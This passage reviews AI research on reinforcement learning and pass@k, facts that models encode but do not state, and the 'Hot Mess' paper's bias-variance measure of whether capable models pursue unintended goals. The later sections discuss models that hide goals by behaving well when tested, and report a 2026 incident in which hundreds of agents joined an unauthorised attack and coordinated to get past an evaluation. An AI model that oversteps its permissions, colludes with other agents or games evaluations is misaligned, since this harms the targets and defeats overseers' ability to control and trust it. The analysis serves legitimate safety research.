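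Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning, as researchers then practised it, did not produce new reasoning and often narrowed the range of problems a model could solve. The evidence for narrowing is mixed. They also trained the same model with six different algorithms. With 256 attempts per problem, all six versions scored slightly higher than the base model on MATH500, an easier test, and three scored a fraction of a point higher on the new competition problems. The clear decline came late in the long run shown in the table, which by then had gone through the same 2,000 problems almost 30 times. Between steps 150 and 450, single-attempt accuracy rose by 16 points on those problems but by only 3 on new ones, so much of the later training may have fitted the model to those particular problems.

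Lucky guesses could also inflate the base model's results. Answers in the 2024 contest are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one in the 1,024 attempts each model got. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. Of the contest problems they could judge, the base model produced at least one fully correct line of reasoning on five of six, and the trained model on four of six. Programming problems, where passing all the tests by luck is nearly impossible, showed the same overall trend.

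A further argument in the paper is less convincing. To show that the trained model's solutions already existed in the base model, the researchers measured their perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text easy to predict:

$$\text{PPL} = e^{L/T}.$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the solution, and $L$ is the total next-token prediction loss over those tokens, given the problem as the preceding text. The trained model's solutions had low perplexity under the base model. But perplexity averages over tokens, so it can hide one decisive step. In a 1,000-token solution, a single token with a one-in-a-million probability under the base model raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%, although the base model would almost never write that token. The comparison also covered only two problems.

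Pass@k can reveal new abilities, as it did with a different kind of training. A model from the same family that learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's written solutions scored well above its base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues attribute the difference to the source of the examples. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, and those that depart far from what it already does are mostly nonsense and earn no reward. A model that imitates a teacher can learn from solutions it would never have found itself.

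### How rare can an ability be and still count?

The dispute depends partly on what counts as having an ability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random typing would eventually produce a correct proof with enough attempts, but they argue that a few hundred or a thousand attempts is a realistic number. That is a sensible cutoff, though ability measured this way is still a matter of degree.

Making existing skills more reliable can also produce results that were out of reach before. Suppose a task has ten steps and a base model gets each one right 30% of the time. It completes the whole task about six times in a million attempts, so pass@256 is about 0.15%. If training raises each step to 90%, the model completes the task 35% of the time. For practical purposes, the ability to do the whole task is new, even though the base model could already do every step.

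Training on the ten-step task alone would rarely achieve this, because a checker that rewards only finished solutions would almost never give a reward. A curriculum that starts with short tasks and lengthens them would avoid the problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), a reply to the 2025 paper, claims in its full title that such training can take models beyond the base model. Researchers at Nvidia had already reported a similar result in 2025 with a method called ProRL. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 training steps on a varied mix of tasks, and it solved some problems that the starting model had failed on every attempt.

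These results are compatible with the earlier ones, since short training on a narrow set of problems may mostly bring out abilities the model already has, while long training on varied problems may also build new ones. Yue and colleagues left open whether more training would change their result, and their largest model had 32 billion weights. Leading laboratories train much larger models for much longer and don't publish the base models, so outsiders can't run the same comparison on current systems.

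Whether further training reveals an ability or creates one may matter less for interpreting an uneven profile than the debate suggests. A base model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts has the necessary parts, so its failures don't show that they are missing. But it lacks a robust mechanism, because it fails to use those parts in the other 99 attempts.

### Facts that models encode but do not state

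Pass@k can also miss knowledge that a model has. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for facts that three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights encode internally but fail to express. They asked roughly 1,700 questions about who someone's spouse is, who wrote a book, which company makes a product, or which record label an artist belongs to. For each question, they collected 1,000 answers from each model and added the correct answer if it was not among them.

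They define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. If $S(q,a)$ is the score a method gives answer $a$ to question $q$, knowledge is the share of pairs of a right answer $a$ and a wrong answer $\tilde{a}$ for which $S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde{a})$. External methods use only the model's output probabilities, either for producing the answer or for replying "True" when asked whether it is correct. The internal method is a probe that the researchers trained on other questions to judge from the model's internal activity whether an answer is right. If the probe ranks answers better than every external method, the model has hidden knowledge.

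One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. These are the scores for Gemma 2 9B:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of producing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
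| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The model would normally answer "BMW", although its internal activity favours "Volvo". This resembles the errors with 9.11, where a familiar association appears to outweigh a correct computation.

Across all the questions, the probe found more knowledge than the best external method in every model, by 40% on average. The difference was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, which was relatively good at judging answers when asked. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts. A score of zero at pass@1000 therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks a fact.

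"Knowledge" has a fairly weak meaning here. The probe's score estimates the probability that an answer is right, so even "Volvo Buses", at 0.465, was slightly more likely wrong than right by that estimate. Picking the best of several candidates is also easier than recalling an answer. And if a question has only four wrong candidates, as this one does, a random ranking would put a single correct answer first one time in five. Chance may therefore account for some of the 9%, but not for the difference across all pairs, where a random ranking would score 50% whichever method is used.

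The hidden facts are also hard to use. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers, accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. It reached 32.0% when they added to the candidates the correct answers that the model had never produced, but doing so requires already knowing those answers.

More recent work points to the same bottleneck in stronger models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia and found that the strongest encoded more than 95% of them. Most of the remaining errors were failures to recall facts, concentrated on rare facts and on questions that reverse the order in which texts usually present a fact, such as asking who wrote a given book when most texts go from the author to the book. Letting a model reason before answering improved its recall without further training. The study covers only single facts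 from an encyclopedia, so the 95% figure can't be applied to obscure knowledge or to reasoning.

This pattern is also evidence against the idea that the model is concealing what it knows, because the gaps in its answers follow the wording of the training text. If the model were withholding facts to serve some aim, we would expect the gaps to follow that aim.

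## Consistent errors and scattered errors

A model that competently pursued a goal of its own would probably make much the same mistake whenever it attempted a given task, while a model that acted incoherently might make a different mistake each time. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses this contrast to ask whether very capable systems will fail by steadily pursuing goals nobody intended or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme.

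### Splitting error into bias and variance

The method, which is standard in statistics, splits a predictor's error into bias and variance. Statisticians usually estimate the two parts by training a model many times. Hägele and colleagues instead keep one trained model fixed and ask it the same question many times.

Suppose a question has four options, of which A is correct. One can write the correct answer as $y = (1, 0, 0, 0)$ and an attempt that picks B as $f = (0, 1, 0, 0)$. If $\bar{f}$ is the average of all attempts, the expected squared error splits exactly into two parts:

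$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - f\rVert^2}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{\lVert y - \bar{f}\rVert^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \bar{f} - f\rVert^2}_{\text{variance}}.$$

Bias measures how far the average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how far individual answers are from the average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error, so it lies between 0 and 1.

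A model that always answers B has an error of $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$. All of it is bias, so the error-incoherence is 0. Another model answers A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each. Half its attempts have an error of 0 and half have an error of 2, so its average error is 1.0. Its average answer is $(0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0)$, and the squared distance between that and the correct answer is $0.5^2 + 0.25^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.375$, which is the bias. The other 0.625 is variance.

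| Answers over many attempts | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| A half the time, B and C a quarter each | 0.375 | 0.625 | 1.0 | 0.625 |
| Each option a quarter of the time | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| A 99% of the time, otherwise B | 0.0002 | 0.0198 | 0.02 | 0.99 |

Random guessing scores only 0.5, although its answers are as scattered as possible, because the average guess is also far from the correct answer. The model that is right 99% of the time scores 0.99, although all its mistakes are the same, because the measure compares each attempt with the model's average behaviour and doesn't compare the mistakes with one another. In general, a model that is right with probability $p$ and always makes the same mistake has an error-incoherence of $p$.

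The researchers add up the variance over all questions in a benchmark and divide it by the total error. Their main results use a related split based on log-probabilities, and the squared-error version gave similar patterns.

### Longer reasoning and more scattered errors

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models, which were current in the summer of 2025 but are old now. The tasks included MMLU, the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems to fix in real software. The researchers also asked safety questions, such as whether a model would accept changes to its training objective.

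Each model attempted every task at least 30 times. For GPQA and MMLU, the researchers used ten different sets of solved examples in the prompt and ran each set three times. They also let the commercial models assign a probability to every option, so that an uncertain model did not have to pick one. Thirty attempts gave stable averages over a benchmark, but not necessarily for a single question.

When the researchers grouped questions by how long a model reasoned about them, errors were more scattered in the groups with longer reasoning. Errors were also more scattered on software tasks in which a model took more actions. Bias is hard to define for safety questions without answer options, so for these the researchers measured only how much the text of the answers varied. This variation generally grew with the length of the reasoning. On one multiple-choice question about being disconnected,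 Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt. The researchers picked this example because its variance was among the highest, but one would still expect a model with a settled wish to stay switched on to answer more consistently.

Models reason longer about hard questions and get more of them wrong. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critical essay, therefore called the result obvious, arguing that harder tasks cause more mistakes and that mistakes are scattered. But a misconception leads to the same wrong answer every time, so mistakes can be consistent. Hägele and colleagues also split attempts at the same question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. Accuracy was similar in both groups, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer attempts.

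This doesn't show that long reasoning causes scatter. A model that is undecided between two answers may both reason longer and answer less consistently. If length itself were the cause, error-incoherence should have risen when the researchers raised the models' reasoning budgets through the settings that developers provide. Instead, it fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

Hägele and colleagues did not study the mechanism, but they suggest that random deviations add up over a long sequence of actions unless something corrects them. Steady deviations also add up, and they do so faster. In an invented example, each step adds a random error with a variance of 1 and a constant push of 0.1 in one direction. Between step 10 and step 1,000, the variance grows from 10 to 1,000, while the squared bias grows from 1 to 10,000. A model with a constant pull towards some wrong outcome should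 therefore make more consistent errors on longer tasks. The researchers found the opposite, which is modest evidence that there was no such pull on these tasks.

The software results are simpler to interpret than the word "incoherence" suggests, because an automatic test can only pass or fail. If the model's code passes a test with probability $p$, the total error is $1-p$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$, so error-incoherence is again $p$. Across the whole benchmark, error-incoherence is an average pass rate that gives more weight to tests the code fails more often. A higher value on long tasks means that more of the failures occurred on tests the model's code sometimes passed. This suggests that the model had the necessary parts but used them unreliably, as does solving a mathematics problem at least once in many attempts.

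Averaging several attempts reduces scatter but not bias. With o4-mini on GPQA, the researchers averaged up to 32 answers at a time, and the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers. For the model that answers A half the time, averaging five answers would reduce the variance to 0.125 and the error-incoherence from 0.625 to 0.25. This works for exam questions, but an agent that has deleted a file or sent a payment usually can't take the average of five attempts.

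### Larger models

The relation between scatter and model size is much less clear. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy MMLU questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, though Hägele and colleagues describe this trend as noisy. Larger models had less bias and less variance throughout, but on hard questions variance fell more slowly than bias. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on MMLU, while Meta's Llama 3 models did not become more incoherent on the hardest questions. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

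Some of the trend on easy questions could come from wrong answer keys, because the calculation assumes there are none. A strong model will give the same correct answer to a mislabelled question every time, and the measure counts this as pure bias. As real mistakes on easy questions disappear, mislabelled questions account for more of the remaining recorded errors, so the errors look more consistent.

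The "Hot Mess" paper's abstract emphasises that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings". *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* calls this selective, because Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of questions and rose only slightly in the hardest group. One of the "Hot Mess" authors replied that two of their three settings show a robust link between intelligence and incoherence, and that only the language models give mixed results.

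However, neither of those two settings measures how consistently a language model errs. One is a survey in which five people ranked 60 entities, including animals, famous people, institutions and AI models, by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The entities judged more intelligent were judged less coherent. The survey measured people's impressions, and its question concerned goals and self-undermining behaviour, not scatter between attempts. The other setting is an artificial experiment with small networks.

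### Networks that imitate an optimizer

In this experiment, the researchers trained networks to copy a simple optimizer, a program that looks for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function in four dimensions:

$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x-b)^{\top} A\,(x-b).$$

The bowl's lowest point is at $b$, and the matrix $A$ makes the bowl curve 50 times as sharply in one direction as in another. From any position, the optimizer takes a step of fixed length in the direction of steepest descent. The researchers recorded 20,000 of its paths, each 4,096 steps long, and wrote every position and step as a string of digits. They trained transformers with 47,000 to 5 million weights to predict the digits of the next step.

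In the test, each network started from 4,096 different positions and took 2,048 steps on its own, adding each predicted step to its current position. Bias and variance describe where the network ended up relative to the lowest point. Larger networks followed the optimizer's path for longer, and their bias fell much faster with size than their variance did. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the correct objective before they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

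Variance has a different meaning here than in the question-answering tests. It is the spread between runs from different starting positions. The networks always chose the most probable digit, so repeating a run would have given the same result, even for a network with a large spread.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* also objects that bias from a lack of ability differs from bias from what a system tends to aim for. The small networks missed the lowest point because they copied the steps badly, not because they were aiming for a different point. A commenter who defended the "Hot Mess" paper replied that the faster fall in bias is still evidence, of uncertain strength, that models learn the right target first.

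The imitation experiment can't be strong evidence about inner misalignment, because the training paths all led to the same lowest point. Unlike CoinRun, it had no second target that fitted the training data equally well. It also doesn't show that the networks search for anything, since a formula that turns a position into a step would be enough to copy this optimizer. By the narrower definition, a network that used such a formula wouldn't be an inner optimizer.

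One of the paper's authors defended using small experiments by pointing out that trends in total loss have often held from toy systems up to large models. But even if the total follows a reliable trend, its split into bias and variance may not. Nobody seems to have repeated the measurement on the leading models of 2026.

### Objections to the measure

The most common objection concerns the word "incoherence", which normally describes someone whose actions work against one another, such as a person who repeatedly makes and abandons the same commitment. A model that did this in exactly the same way on every attempt would have an error-incoherence of 0. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* accuses the researchers of switching between the ordinary and statistical meanings, so that a statistical result seems to show that capable AI will not pursue goals coherently.

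The researchers partly agreed. One of them wrote in the discussion under the essay that the word had caused a lot of confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The same researcher named two other kinds of coherence that the study did not measure: how few errors a model makes, and whether its errors within a single attempt resemble one another. The revised paper uses the term "error-incoherence". The team also toned down its blog post, which one author admitted had been hasty and partly sloppy, while maintaining that the criticism of the paper itself was mistaken. In the revised post, Hägele and colleagues call the results "a piece of evidence" that future failures may look more like industrial accidents, and give the example of an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry.

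Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, accepts that answers vary more on complex tasks but says that calling high variance "incoherence" is a conceptual claim the measurement can't support. She worries more about models whose answers gradually drift away from the truth while still passing the usual tests. (She has founded a company that offers a method for detecting such drift.) Hägele and colleagues' method would register steady drift as bias if someone had the correct answers. It can't be used where nobody has them, and they list the need for well-defined targets as a limitation.

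Another objection is that the share of error due to variance doesn't measure the total error. The critical essay gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Almost all of its error is variance, but that isn't enough to tell whether the model is safe. One of the paper's authors replied that this would be a much better position to be in, because any unintended goal would differ between copies of the model and change over time. That doesn't follow, because the model that answers B once in a hundred attempts has an error-incoherence of 0.99 even though its errors are identical. If B stood for a particular harmful action, a million copies making one attempt each would take it about 10,000 times.

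Consistent errors also have many causes other than goals. The small models that answered "1" to almost every letter-counting question erred very consistently, with no apparent purpose. *From drift to hot mess failures* describes a similar effect in practice, where a loosely worded prompt lets a model fall back on a generic response that is stable but can be wrong every time.

Hägele and colleagues themselves divide bias into two parts:

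$$\text{bias} = \text{bias}_{\text{mesa}} + \text{bias}_{\text{spec}}.$$

The first part of the bias is the gap between the model's average behaviour and the training objective, and it includes both inner misalignment and inability. The second part, objective mismatch, is the gap between the training objective and what people intended. The researchers think it was negligible on their tasks. On a science question, a consistent wrong answer is almost certainly due to inability. A falling share of bias on GPQA is therefore weak evidence about whether models have goals of their own, and anyone applying the three-step test would still have to find out whether the behaviour competently served another goal.

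Scattered errors can have different causes too. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* distinguishes an agent that loses sight of important information during a long task, one that never looks for the information, and one that has it and still chooses badly. The author proposes repeating failed tasks with the information inserted just before the decision, which is in effect a test for lost input. The next step is to repeat them with an explicit way to ask for more. Failures that persist after both changes would point to a problem with the model's values. The author predicts that lost information explains most of the scatter, which would fit the increase with length, but reports no results.

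### What consistency can say about goals

There is a reasonable argument that scattered failures are evidence against a competent inner goal. The commenter who defended the paper describes a hypothetical model that is very good at achieving things but has the wrong objective. Such a model can identify the action that best serves its objective and would normally choose it, so its failures should resemble one another. If it picked a new objective at random each time, it would tend to undo its earlier work and wouldn't be very competent over long periods. Finding mostly scattered errors in capable models would then make this kind of misalignment less likely. However, the same commenter considers the paper's results extremely weak evidence about much more capable AI.

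The argument has exceptions. Sometimes the best strategy is to act at random, as in rock-paper-scissors, where a player who favours one move is easy to beat. Another commenter pointed out that excellent play could therefore be scored as noise on a measure of consistency. A goal can also lead to different actions when circumstances differ slightly. For example, a driver heading to the airport takes another road when the first is closed. The outcome should stay the same, but a measurement that records only actions can miss it.

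A model that deliberately hides its goal is a harder case. One of the paper's authors says that such a model would show up as bias, because it consistently brings about an outcome people don't want. This is true only when the model acts on the goal. If it behaves well whenever it suspects a test, its hidden goal adds no error to the test results, and its ordinary mistakes may be scattered. The critical essay similarly argues that deceptive systems could look incoherent and friendly while someone is measuring them.

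Events in the summer of 2026 fit poorly with the idea that AI is absent-minded. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), the research institute METR found in August that roughly 700 OpenAI agents had joined one unauthorised attack on another AI company. METR also found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned message board, apparently to work out how to get past an evaluation.

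Suppose that all 700 attackers were among the 1,200 agents on the message board. If we count each agent as one attempt and joining the attack as the error, error-incoherence is about 0.42, the share of agents that stayed out. By this measure, over 40% of the error would be scatter, even though 700 agents took part in the same attack. The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, but these agents could influence one another. They may have acted alike because of a shared tendency, messages that spread through the group, or both.

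The incident doesn't refute Hägele and colleagues, who measured single models on tasks with known answers and predicted only that consistent pursuit of unintended goals would be less likely. They also warned that their results make badly chosen training objectives a relatively greater concern. Agents that go to great lengths to get past an evaluation could be an example, if their training had rewarded high scores however they were achieved. The underlying fault would then be a mismatch between the training objective and what the developers intended, even though the attack was highly coordinated. We can't tell from the number of agents that joined whether training had rewarded the goal they pursued.

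A better way to test for a goal is to change the situation in ways that should matter only to that goal and see whether the same outcome recurs. For the July attack, researchers could give the same task to agents that have no contact with each other, in closed environments, and see how many attempt something similar. They could then change the evaluation so that an attack no longer helps. If the attempts stopped, the agents had probably been after the evaluation result. If the attempts continued and consistently served some other end, inner misalignment would become a serious possibility.
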